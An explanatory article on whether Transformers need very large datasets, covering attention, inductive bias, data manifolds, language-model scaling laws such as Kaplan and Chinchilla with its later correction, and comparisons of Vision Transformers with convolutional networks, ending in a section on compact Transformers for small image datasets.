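# Do Transformers need very large datasets? Scaling laws and the low-dimensional-manifold argument

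## The two claims and the terms they rest on

A Transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes by working through examples. Transformers underlie today's large language models, and engineers also use them on images, robot measurements and physical simulations. Researchers disagree about how many examples Transformers need. The common view is that they need a great many. *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024) calls the requirement "vast", and *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) describes their need for large amounts of data as "well known". The opposing view is that the amount of data needed depends on the problem rather than the network. If a few numbers are enough to describe each observation, and the quantity to predict changes gradually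 with those numbers, then a small Transformer should learn from little data.

### What a Transformer does with its data

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for translating text. A Transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. The paper's English-German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then updates every vector using an operation called attention.

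In attention, the network computes three more vectors from the vector of each token i: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j by multiplying matching entries and adding the products to get a score, which it divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key. For each token i, it then converts the scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to one. The output for token i is the weighted sum a_i1·v_1 + a_i2·v_2 + … over all the tokens. A small ordinary network then processes each token's result separately, and these steps repeat in each of several layers. The network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, including those used to compute the queries, keys and values.

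That weighted sum does not depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token's vector a set of numbers that marks its place in the sequence.

What counts as a training example depends on the material. Plain text supplies both the input and the target, since the network reads a passage and predicts the next token. For images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, becomes a sequence of 196 tokens, and the training example is the image and a label for its content. For a measured trajectory, such as the path of a planet, a token can be the system's state at one moment, and the network predicts the next state from the earlier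 ones.

### Loss, epochs and power laws

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. When the network predicts a measured quantity, the loss is usually the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. When it predicts a token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss on the training examples. One full pass through those examples is an epoch. Researchers judge the result on fresh examples because a large network can memorise its training set and still predict new examples poorly, which is called overfitting.

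Some loss always remains. Many words can follow "she opened the", and no amount of training reveals which one a given author chose. Researchers call this remainder the irreducible loss, E, and everything above it the excess loss. A scaling law is a formula that they fit to the losses of many trained networks. The usual form, which also appears in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), is

L(N, n) = E + A/N^α_N + B/n^α

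where N is the number of parameters, n is the amount of training data, and A, B, α_N and α are constants that come out of the fit. The last two terms are power laws: multiplying n by some factor always divides the data term by a matching factor, wherever one starts. The exponent α fixes the price. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is 4 times as much if α is 1/2 and 1,024 times as much if α is 1/10. A power law has no bend at which the data become "enough". Any threshold comes from the accuracy that somebody has decided to ask for.

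### Why weaker assumptions suggest a need for more data

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learning method must have some way of preferring one rule over another. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever makes a method favour one solution over another independently of the observed data. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly as the smallest set of assumptions from which, together with the training data and a new input, the method's prediction can be deduced.

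Two older designs make strong assumptions of this kind. A convolutional network, long the standard for images, slides a small filter across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. This builds in locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) defines as the notion that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. It also assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so the network does not have to see the same object at every location. *Statistical Foundation Behind Machine Learning and Its Impact on Computer Vision* (2022) describes this as removing redundant training data. A recurrent network, the older standard for sequences, reads one step at a time, updating a running summary with the same rule at each step. It assumes that the rule does not change over time and that the summary holds whatever matters about the past.

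Attention assumes much less, and Mijangos and colleagues show that its basic form presupposes only that every element may relate to every other. The form used to generate text hides later tokens from earlier ones, which adds only an order. In the image Transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the position markers start out with no information about which patches are neighbours. If each row has 14 patches, the network has to learn from examples that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

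The argument that Transformers need large datasets is that a network without a correct built-in assumption needs more examples to make up for it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that Transformers "do not generalize well when trained on insufficient amounts of data", and *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, gives the same reason for the large datasets in that field.

I would be wrong to read an amount off this argument, though; it gives only a direction.

 

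Battaglia and colleagues describe inductive bias as giving up flexibility in order to need less data, and they add that a badly matched assumption makes results worse. Transformers make assumptions too. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) attributes to them a strong bias towards simple functions, which should reduce the data they need when the true rule is simple and increase it when it is not. It is also unclear how long the advantage of built-in assumptions lasts as the dataset grows. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) describes the common intuition that these assumptions help most when data are scarce, because a network with enough examples can learn the same regularities from the data.

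### Dimension and smoothness

The opposing argument starts from the data. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a camera filming a pendulum. At 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, each frame has an ambient dimension m, the number of coordinates in which the data are recorded, of 49,152. Two numbers, its angle and angular velocity, determine the pendulum's state. One frame shows the angle but not the velocity, so Chen and colleagues use pairs of consecutive frames, which contain 98,304 numbers. As the angle and velocity take all their possible values, these pairs trace out a two-dimensional surface in the 98,304-dimensional space. Nearly all the other points in that space are pairs of images that the camera will never record.

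The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe where the data lie, here two. The surface they lie on is the data manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space of d dimensions from close up, however it curves overall. The coordinates are counted locally because a single set of d coordinates may not cover the whole manifold without a break. For example, if the pendulum can swing over the top, its single frames form a closed loop. One coordinate describes any short stretch of the loop, but a single coordinate for the whole loop has to jump somewhere, as an angle jumps from 359 degrees to 0. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* (Floryan, 2021) handles this by representing a manifold as joined patches, each with its own coordinates.

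Low dimension is no help unless nearby inputs also have similar answers. Smoothness is a limit on how fast the answer f(x) can change as the input x changes. The Hölder condition states it as

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ H·‖x − x′‖^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs and H is a constant. With β = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition: moving the input by some distance changes the answer by at most H times that distance. Each example then carries information about its neighbours. A function on a line that takes an unrelated value at every point has a one-dimensional input, and no number of examples will reveal the next value. Smoothness without low dimension is weak too, since a grid with ten points per axis has 100 points in two dimensions and 10^20 in twenty.

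The size of H also matters. A double pendulum's state a hundredth of a second from now changes gradually with its current state, but its state a minute from now can depend on differences too small to measure. A long forecast of this four-variable system is therefore a far rougher function than a short one.

The choice of tokens can also destroy smoothness. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on planetary orbits that divided each axis, from −50 to 50 times the Earth-Sun distance, into 7,000 bins. Each bin was a separate token with a random starting vector, so adjacent bins, about two million kilometres apart, began as unrelated as bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Entering the coordinates directly as numbers avoids this.

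### What "needs" means, and what to count

The statement that Transformers need a lot of data can answer any of these questions:

1. How much data does a Transformer, starting from scratch, take to reach a stated accuracy?
2. How much does it take before it beats another architecture on the same data?
3. Does it keep improving as the data grow?

The question of whether Transformers need very large datasets can have several correct answers. Suppose a Transformer predicts a pendulum's motion to within one percent after training on 200 recorded swings, a recurrent network does so after 50, and both are still improving at a million. One person could correctly report that the Transformer needs little data, another that it needs four times as much as the recurrent network, and a third that more data keeps helping.

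Writers often conflate these meanings. The remark by Dosovitskiy and colleagues about insufficient data explains a comparison with convolutional networks. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) keeps to that sense, saying that a Transformer needs much data "to outperform other models". *Transformers in Vision* turns the point into an absolute requirement of hundreds of millions of images for reasonable performance on a standard test, but a network can be less accurate than another and still be accurate enough to use.

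The size of a dataset can be counted in several ways. The number of unique samples counts each sample once, however often training reuses it, and n in the scaling law above means unique data. The number of samples seen includes every repetition, so training on 1.3 million pictures for 100 epochs gives 130 million samples seen. Altered copies, such as mirror images, add variety without adding to the unique count. Pretraining trains a network on a broad dataset before it is trained on the task of interest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested networks on tasks with 1,000 training examples each, after pretraining some of them on 303 million images. The training data for one of those pretrained networks can be counted as 1,000 pictures if only the task's own examples are included, or about 303 million if the pretraining images are included too.

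Dataset sizes are also hard to compare because papers measure them in different units. *VertiFormer* (2025), on a Transformer for off-road robots, gives its training data as one hour of driving. Liu and colleagues count each orbit as 100 tokens, one per recorded position, although positions on a single orbit are far from independent. A larger dataset also usually means longer training, so a fair test has to separate the effects of the two. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* varies the number of unique tokens while keeping the computing budget fixed.

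### The claims in their strongest form

The data-hungry claim is strongest as a claim about the architecture. Because attention builds in few assumptions about the data, a Transformer trained from scratch needs more unique data than a network with suitable assumptions. Its excess loss also falls slowly, so each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data. Marshall and Barron expect advances in robotics to require exponentially increasing amounts of data.

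A clear counterexample would be a Transformer without pretraining that matches a convolutional or recurrent network on the same small dataset when both are tuned with equal care. A pretrained Transformer that learns a new task from 1,000 examples would not count, since the earlier data may have supplied the missing assumptions. The claim would also be weaker if other architectures showed the same small exponent on the same data, because the slow improvement would then come from the data, and attention could at most explain a constant gap between architectures.

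Havrilla and Liao (2024) make the strongest statement of the low-dimensional claim in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*. They prove an upper bound on a Transformer's error in which the data exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension d and the smoothness β, while the ambient dimension enters only as a multiplying factor. They also apply the idea to text. The theorem assumes independent samples that lie exactly on a manifold, a target that satisfies the Hölder condition, and training that finds the best possible fit within a suitable class of networks. Real training guarantees none of these conditions. Low dimension is also not the only way to avoid the curse of dimensionality. *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (2026) lists stronger assumptions about the function as another.

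Evidence against this claim would include a well-tuned Transformer that still needs enormous amounts of data to learn a smooth system of known low dimension. It would also include the same network improving at very different rates on datasets of equal dimension and smoothness, or a scaling exponent that stays the same when an experimenter changes only the dimension. A small Transformer's success on a pendulum is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because a recurrent network might have needed only a tenth of the data.

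Both claims can be partly true. Text may be slow to learn because its intrinsic dimension is high, and Transformers may also need extra examples on every kind of data because their assumptions are weak. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary the data while holding the architecture fixed, and others that vary the architecture while holding the data fixed.

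## Scaling laws measured on language models

Much of the evidence that Transformers need a great deal of data comes from language models, because text is plentiful enough for researchers to vary the amount a thousandfold. In a scaling study, researchers train separate networks with many combinations of model size and dataset size, and record each network's loss on text it has not seen. They then fit a formula with a few free constants to these losses and use it to predict the loss of a network larger than any they have trained. The prediction is valuable because a company can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

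Compute, the third quantity, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to run the network and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so training a model with N parameters on n tokens takes about 6Nn operations. If compute is fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

### Two laws and a correction

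Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their text was a collection of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. To measure the effect of data alone, they took one large network, trained it on subsets of the collection, and stopped each run when the loss on test text no longer fell. The smallest datasets in their experiments had about 22 million tokens. They fitted

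L(n) = (5.4 × 10^13 / n)^0.095

and found a similar law for model size when text was plentiful, with an exponent α_N of 0.076. Doubling the text multiplies this loss by 2^(−0.095), or 0.94. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums up both laws as a gain of a few percent for each doubling.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that ten times the compute should be used to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". In the same year, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

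In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about the split. They trained over 400 Transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A training run makes large parameter changes at first and smaller ones later, on a preset schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the network was still making large changes. A run scheduled to end at that point would have done better, so their method made short training on little text look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched each schedule to the length of its run.

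They then estimated the best split in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, they varied the model size within nine fixed budgets, and they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, n) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/n^0.28

The best split follows from the formula. Within a fixed budget, making the model one percent larger means using about one percent less text. The model-size term then shrinks by about α_N percent and the data term grows by about α percent. The budget is best spent when these two changes cancel, which happens when

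α_N · A/N^α_N = α · B/n^α

The best N therefore grows with compute C as C^(α/(α + α_N)). If α and α_N are equal, model size and the amount of text both grow as the square root of compute, and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. All three methods gave approximately this result. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times larger and train on about three times as much text.

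Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

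The formula itself had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

L(N, n) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/n^0.37

Their data exponent, which sets how fast loss falls as data grows, is 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, well above the original 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program stopping before it reached the best constants. Rounding the original exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The faulty constants had also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants give about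 20, so the practical advice still holds.

Even the corrected exponent depends on the formula used to fit it. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted a separate curve to the recovered data for each model size and got data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, averaging 0.41. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of model size and data interact instead of adding up. In one large collection of runs, its error in predicting the results of training on more text was less than half that of the Chinchilla formula.

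### How much data halves the loss

A halving requires 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is about 12 times for Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28 and about 1,500 times for Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095. The two figures are not estimates of the same thing, because each refers to halving a different quantity.

The factor of 12 is the increase in data that halves the excess loss of a model so large that its size no longer limits it. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for irreducible loss, so its factor of 1,500 is the increase that halves the whole loss. The formula gives a loss of about 2.1 for their full collection of 23 billion tokens, and half of that is 1.05. But Kaplan and colleagues suggested 1.7 as a rough figure for the unpredictability of text. If that is even roughly right, the loss cannot fall to 1.05, even with 1,500 times the data.

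Leaving out the irreducible loss also lowers the fitted exponent. Suppose the loss of a very large model follows the corrected curve, 1.82 + 2085/n^0.366. Between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, the excess loss falls from 0.59 to 0.11, a factor of more than five, but the total loss falls only from 2.41 to 1.93. A pure power law drawn through those two totals would have an exponent of 0.048, about an eighth of the true one. At any point on the curve, the apparent exponent is α(L − E)/L, where α is the true exponent, L is the total loss and E is the irreducible loss, so it shrinks as the loss falls toward E.

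Barkeshli and colleagues show the same effect in real models. They fitted the losses of six models from the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a term for irreducible loss. Leaving the term out cut the model-size exponent nearly in half and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

E is hard to estimate because it can't be observed directly. It is the loss at which the curve would flatten far beyond the data, and a fit can offset a lower E with a smaller exponent. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, fitted a related formula to a modern recurrent network. Their constants put the irreducible loss at about 1.12 and imply that a very large model's excess loss falls as data grows, with an exponent of about 0.16. They used different text, a different network and a more flexible formula, so this exponent does not contradict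 the Chinchilla fits, but it shows how much the data needed to halve the excess loss can vary.

| Fit | Irreducible loss | Data exponent | Data needed for a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none in the formula | 0.095 | about 1,500 times, for the whole loss |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.28 | about 12 times, for the excess |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 1.82 | 0.37 | about 7 times, for the excess |
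| Barkeshli and colleagues, same runs | one value per model size | mostly 0.3 to 0.6 | about 3 to 10 times, for the excess |
| Beck and colleagues, recurrent network | 1.12 | 0.16 | about 75 times, for the excess |

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, and limited model size and limited data contribute almost equally to the rest. Halving the part due to limited data would take about seven times as much data, or more than 9 trillion tokens, and would lower the predicted loss to about 1.94.

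Such small differences in loss can matter in practice. By the same formula, Gopher's loss is only about 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU. Differences in their training, such as the optimiser, may explain some of that gap. Still, a flat loss curve does not mean that the extra text had no benefit.

### Tokens per parameter since Chinchilla

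The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute used to run the model after training. Each answer takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so a company with many users saves money by training a smaller model on more text than the ratio suggests. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that developers rarely train the models they deploy at the compute-optimal ratio.

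Meta trained the largest model in its 2024 Llama 3 family, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. It trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

More text keeps helping at such ratios. Beck and colleagues trained Transformers and recurrent networks in 672 runs, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with planned ratios from 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter. They fitted loss as a power law in compute, separately for each ratio. For Transformers, the exponent stayed between 0.047 and 0.050 from 22 to 550 tokens per parameter, so training far past the optimum did not sharply reduce the returns to compute. These small exponents can't be compared with those in the Chinchilla formula because the fits have no irreducible-loss term.

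The compute-optimal amount of training data depends on the training method. Stern and colleagues trained a model of 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, or 57 per parameter, and described this as about 12 times the compute-optimal amount, which implies an optimum near five tokens per parameter for their method. Beck and colleagues found that the optimum also depends on sequence length. The compute needed for attention rises with the square of the length, so on long sequences the best use of a fixed amount of compute is a smaller Transformer trained on fewer tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better text lowers the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

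The two original laws disagree partly because researchers counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the starting vectors for the words in the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with the same two-layer Transformers. When they counted the embeddings, the best model size and the best amount of text grew with compute at nearly the same rate. Excluding the embeddings made the best model size grow as compute to the power 0.74, almost exactly the 0.73 Kaplan and colleagues reported.

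Training sets of trillions of tokens are therefore poor evidence of how much data a Transformer needs. Their size reflects the budget, the quality of the text, the training recipe and the cost of serving users. GPT-3 worked despite being trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, although it would have been better with more text and fewer parameters.

### One recipe and mostly one reading

The training runs behind the Chinchilla formula ended before they had used all the available text once. The number of unique tokens and the amount of training therefore rose together, and the data term B/n^α contains both effects. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise attribute this term to making only a finite number of training steps on a sample of the text. Their exponent measures how quickly the loss falls as a model trains on more new text, not how much a Transformer could learn from repeated passes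 over a fixed amount of text.

Kaplan and colleagues came closer to answering the second question by training on fixed subsets until the test loss stopped improving. But to limit memorisation, they switched off a random tenth of the network's units at each step, and they did not adjust this fraction for smaller datasets. Their joint formula for model size and data also fitted poorly at about 20 million tokens, the smallest dataset they tried. They warned that better safeguards, or adding altered copies of the data, could change the results qualitatively as well as quantitatively. Because of these limits, training on a small fixed text needs its own experiments.

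Neither law contains a minimum dataset. The nearest thing is an estimate by Kaplan and colleagues of the text that a model needs to avoid noticeable overfitting, meaning a loss within about 0.02 of what the same model would reach with unlimited text. Their formula is roughly

n ≥ 5,000 · N^0.74

This gives about 23 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 140 million tokens for one with a million. Smaller models need fewer tokens, and allowing a gap larger than 0.02 would also reduce the number needed.

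The exponents might also be improved. Hoffmann and colleagues compared theirs with 1/2, which theory gives as the best guaranteed rate for this kind of single-pass training, and urged future work to raise it. These experiments leave open how far the laws carry over to other material. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on a second web collection and on computer code, and the best split between model size and amount of data barely changed. This gives some support to the 20-to-1 rule, but it does not show that code and prose have the same data exponent. Image models have their own scaling curves, and when Barkeshli and colleagues replaced text with random walks on artificial graphs, the losses still followed power laws, with larger exponents.

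### Recurrent networks on the same text

If attention causes the slow returns, another architecture trained on the same text should improve faster. Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the usual recurrent networks before Transformers, using the same data and passage length for both. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of equal size, but did worse on later tokens, where a good prediction depends on more of the preceding text.

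In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) interpret these results as showing that the two architectures have very similar exponents and that their losses differ only by a constant factor. On that reading, the slope of the loss curve depends on the text, and the architecture only shifts the curve up or down. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a survey of past language models, is consistent with this. When its statistical models allowed the exponents to change over the years, the estimated changes were very small, and nearly all the progress appeared as constant gains in efficiency.

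However, the exponents that Sharma and Kaplan had in mind describe how loss changes as parameters are added. Two architectures could have the same exponent for model size and still differ in how much they improve with more text.

Newer experiments have given conflicting results about the slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 before fitting. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest loss target and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. This widening gap means that the two architectures have different scaling exponents. However, the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs at larger sizes.

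Beck and colleagues compared Transformers with xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The compute exponents were almost the same, at 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for Transformers. Leaving out the irreducible loss lowers both sets of exponents by a similar proportion, because the two kinds of network reached similar losses. It therefore affects the comparison less than the individual values. For a given compute budget, the best xLSTM and the best Transformer also used similar amounts of text. The xLSTM reached a lower loss, and Beck and colleagues attribute this to its operations needing less compute, which allows a larger model within the same budget.

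These results can be reconciled if the older LSTM had a weakness that grew with scale and the redesign removed it. Either way, they do not support the idea that attention causes the slow returns on text. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer improved faster with scale than the LSTM, while Beck and colleagues found almost no difference in slope between the Transformer and a network without attention. The slow returns more likely come from the text itself, or from something all these networks share, such as the way they are trained.

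The other half of the data-hungry claim is harder to test with these comparisons. It holds that weak assumptions put a Transformer at a disadvantage. Any such disadvantage should be largest on small datasets, but nearly all of these comparisons gave both architectures as much text as they could use. A recurrent network might still outperform a Transformer when both are trained on a few million tokens.

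## Image recognition with Transformers and convolutional networks

Much of Transformers' reputation for needing very large datasets comes from experiments on images. Researchers compared them with convolutional networks on labelled datasets ranging from two thousand images to several billion.

### The Vision Transformer

Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed the text Transformer as little as possible. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) flattens each patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels into 768 numbers and multiplies these by a learned matrix to get the patch's token vector. They also add an extra token to the sequence that doesn't correspond to any patch. After the last layer, the network predicts the picture's class from this token alone, so attention has to move information into it from the patches.

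The researchers pretrained a separate copy of the network on each of three image collections. ImageNet has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, ImageNet-21k has 14 million in 21,000 classes, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection, has 303 million in 18,000 classes. They then continued training each copy on ImageNet, a step called fine-tuning, and measured its accuracy, the share of test pictures for which its first guess was right.

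| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet | On ImageNet-21k | On JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 77.9% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| ViT-Large | 307 million | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | not reported | 85.1% | 88.0% |

When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the Transformers scored a few points below ResNets (residual networks, the standard convolutional design of the time) of similar size. With JFT-300M and some refinements in fine-tuning, ViT-Large reached 87.8 percent accuracy and ViT-Huge 88.6, while a very large ResNet pretrained on the same pictures reached 87.5. The benefit of JFT-300M depended on the size of the network. ViT-Base gained only 0.2 points over pretraining on ImageNet-21k, although JFT-300M has about 20 times as many pictures.

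Training length as well as the number of pictures differed between columns. Training on ImageNet lasted 300 epochs, or about 390 million samples, while ViT-Large trained on JFT-300M for 14 epochs, or about 4.2 billion samples. In a second, more direct comparison of the two designs, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained Transformers and ResNets on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT pictures and on the full collection, with the same settings throughout. A small Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed on 9 million pictures but better on 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal.

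This crossover is the best evidence for calling Transformers "data-hungry". But Dosovitskiy and colleagues added no extra regularization to limit overfitting on the smaller subsets, because they wanted to study the properties of the networks themselves. The Transformers overfitted more than the ResNets, and later work showed how much the result can change with regularization.

The trained network had also learned some of the structure that is built into a convolutional network. The position markers of nearby patches had become similar, the pattern of similarities reflected the image's rows and columns, and some attention operations in the early layers used only nearby patches.

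### Billions of images, for both designs

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues extended the experiment to networks of 5 million to 2 billion parameters and collections of 1 million to 3 billion images. In one test they froze each pretrained network and fitted a simple classifier on top, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. When ViT-Large was pretrained on 30 million images, its error never fell below 27 percent, however long it trained, but with larger collections it fell to 19 percent. The largest networks were still improving as the collection grew from one billion images to three billion, while the network with 5 million parameters made about the same number of errors whatever the size of the collection.

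The error fell as a power law across more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The curve flattened at the low end, because even a trivial guess is sometimes right, and at the high end, because some errors seemed to remain at any scale. The same curve fitted runs on 1 to 13 million ImageNet-21k images. Larger networks also learned more from each image. The 5-million-parameter network needed nearly 100 times as many training samples as ViT-Large to match it on the ten-image test, and about 20 times as many when the whole network was fine-tuned.

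When Zhai and colleagues replaced JFT-300M with its successor, which has three billion pictures, accuracy rose by about one point. The advantage appeared before the network had seen as many pictures as JFT-300M holds, so it had not yet repeated any from either collection. Some of the gain must therefore have come from the content of the new pictures and labels, not just from having more unique pictures.

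*Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) fitted a data exponent of about 0.65 for Vision Transformers on the three-billion-image collection. This exponent cannot be compared directly with the smaller ones for text, because it describes classification error rather than language-model loss.

None of these curves shows that Transformers benefit more from large datasets than convolutional networks do. ResNets were already an old design in 2020, and newer convolutional networks did better. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists one of them, NFNet-F4+, at 89.2 percent on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M, compared with 88.6 for ViT-Huge. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained NFNet networks on a version of JFT with 4 billion images. Their best network reached 90.4 percent, compared with 90.2 and 90.3 for Vision Transformers that, by their estimate, needed slightly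 more compute.

The match is approximate, because the Transformers had learned from the three-billion-picture version and Smith and colleagues took those scores from earlier papers. Still, the best earlier NFNet score without extra data was 86.8 percent, so NFNets gained more than three points with billions of pictures and a larger network. Convolutional networks, like Transformers, therefore keep improving at that scale. The remaining evidence that Transformers need unusually large datasets is their weakness on smaller ones.

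### The same Transformer, trained differently

In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) addressed that weakness by changing the training recipe. Their network, DeiT, has the same architecture as ViT-Base and was trained only on ImageNet pictures. The recipe relies on augmentation, which means training on altered copies: pictures with distorted colours or shapes, a rectangle blanked out, or a piece of another picture pasted in, as well as blends of two pictures. It also skips random layers during training to discourage memorisation.

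At the resolution used in the original tests, the new recipe raised accuracy from 77.9 to 83.1 percent. The same architecture pretrained on JFT-300M had scored 84.2 percent, so the new recipe recovered about five of the six points that had seemed to require another 300 million pictures. The extra pictures are still useful, since the JFT network used the older recipe and larger networks gained more from JFT.

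The result depended heavily on the training settings. Without the blending and pasting, accuracy at the lower training resolution fell from 81.8 to 75.8 percent. When Touvron and colleagues removed either the blanked-out rectangles or the skipped layers, training failed and accuracy stayed below 5 percent, possibly because the other settings no longer suited the network. A Transformer trained with slightly wrong settings can therefore appear to lack data.

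They also tried distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's answers as well as from the true labels. A convolutional teacher with 80.0 percent accuracy produced a student with 82.7 percent, while a Transformer teacher with 81.8 percent produced a student with 81.9 percent. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably picked up the convolutional network's assumptions, which include locality. It would have learned them from the teacher's answers, since its own architecture was a plain Transformer except for one extra token for those answers. With the best convolutional teacher and longer training, DeiT reached 85.2 percent at the higher resolution, above the JFT-300M result.

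The most useful comparison is between models trained without the teacher. Touvron and colleagues trained convolutional networks called RegNets on the same images as the Transformers, with a similar recipe. With about 85 million parameters, the RegNet scored 82.9 percent and the plain Transformer 81.8 percent. With about 22 million, the RegNet scored 80.0 percent and the Transformer 79.8 percent.

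They then trained the larger pair from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, each only 32 pixels wide. The RegNet reached 98.0 percent accuracy and the plain Transformer 97.5. Fifty thousand pictures is very little unique data for a Transformer with 86 million parameters, but the training was long, running for up to 7,200 epochs, or 360 million samples counting repeats. A Transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached 99.1 percent on the same task, so more varied pictures still helped.

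### Putting locality back into the network

Hassani, Walton and colleagues (2021) trained much smaller networks on CIFAR-10 in *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers*. Part of the problem was the size of the patches. Cutting a picture 32 pixels wide into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives a sequence of four tokens, so attention has little to relate. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the sequence has 64 tokens, and the accuracy of a plain Transformer with 3.7 million parameters rose from 78.5 to 93.6 percent.

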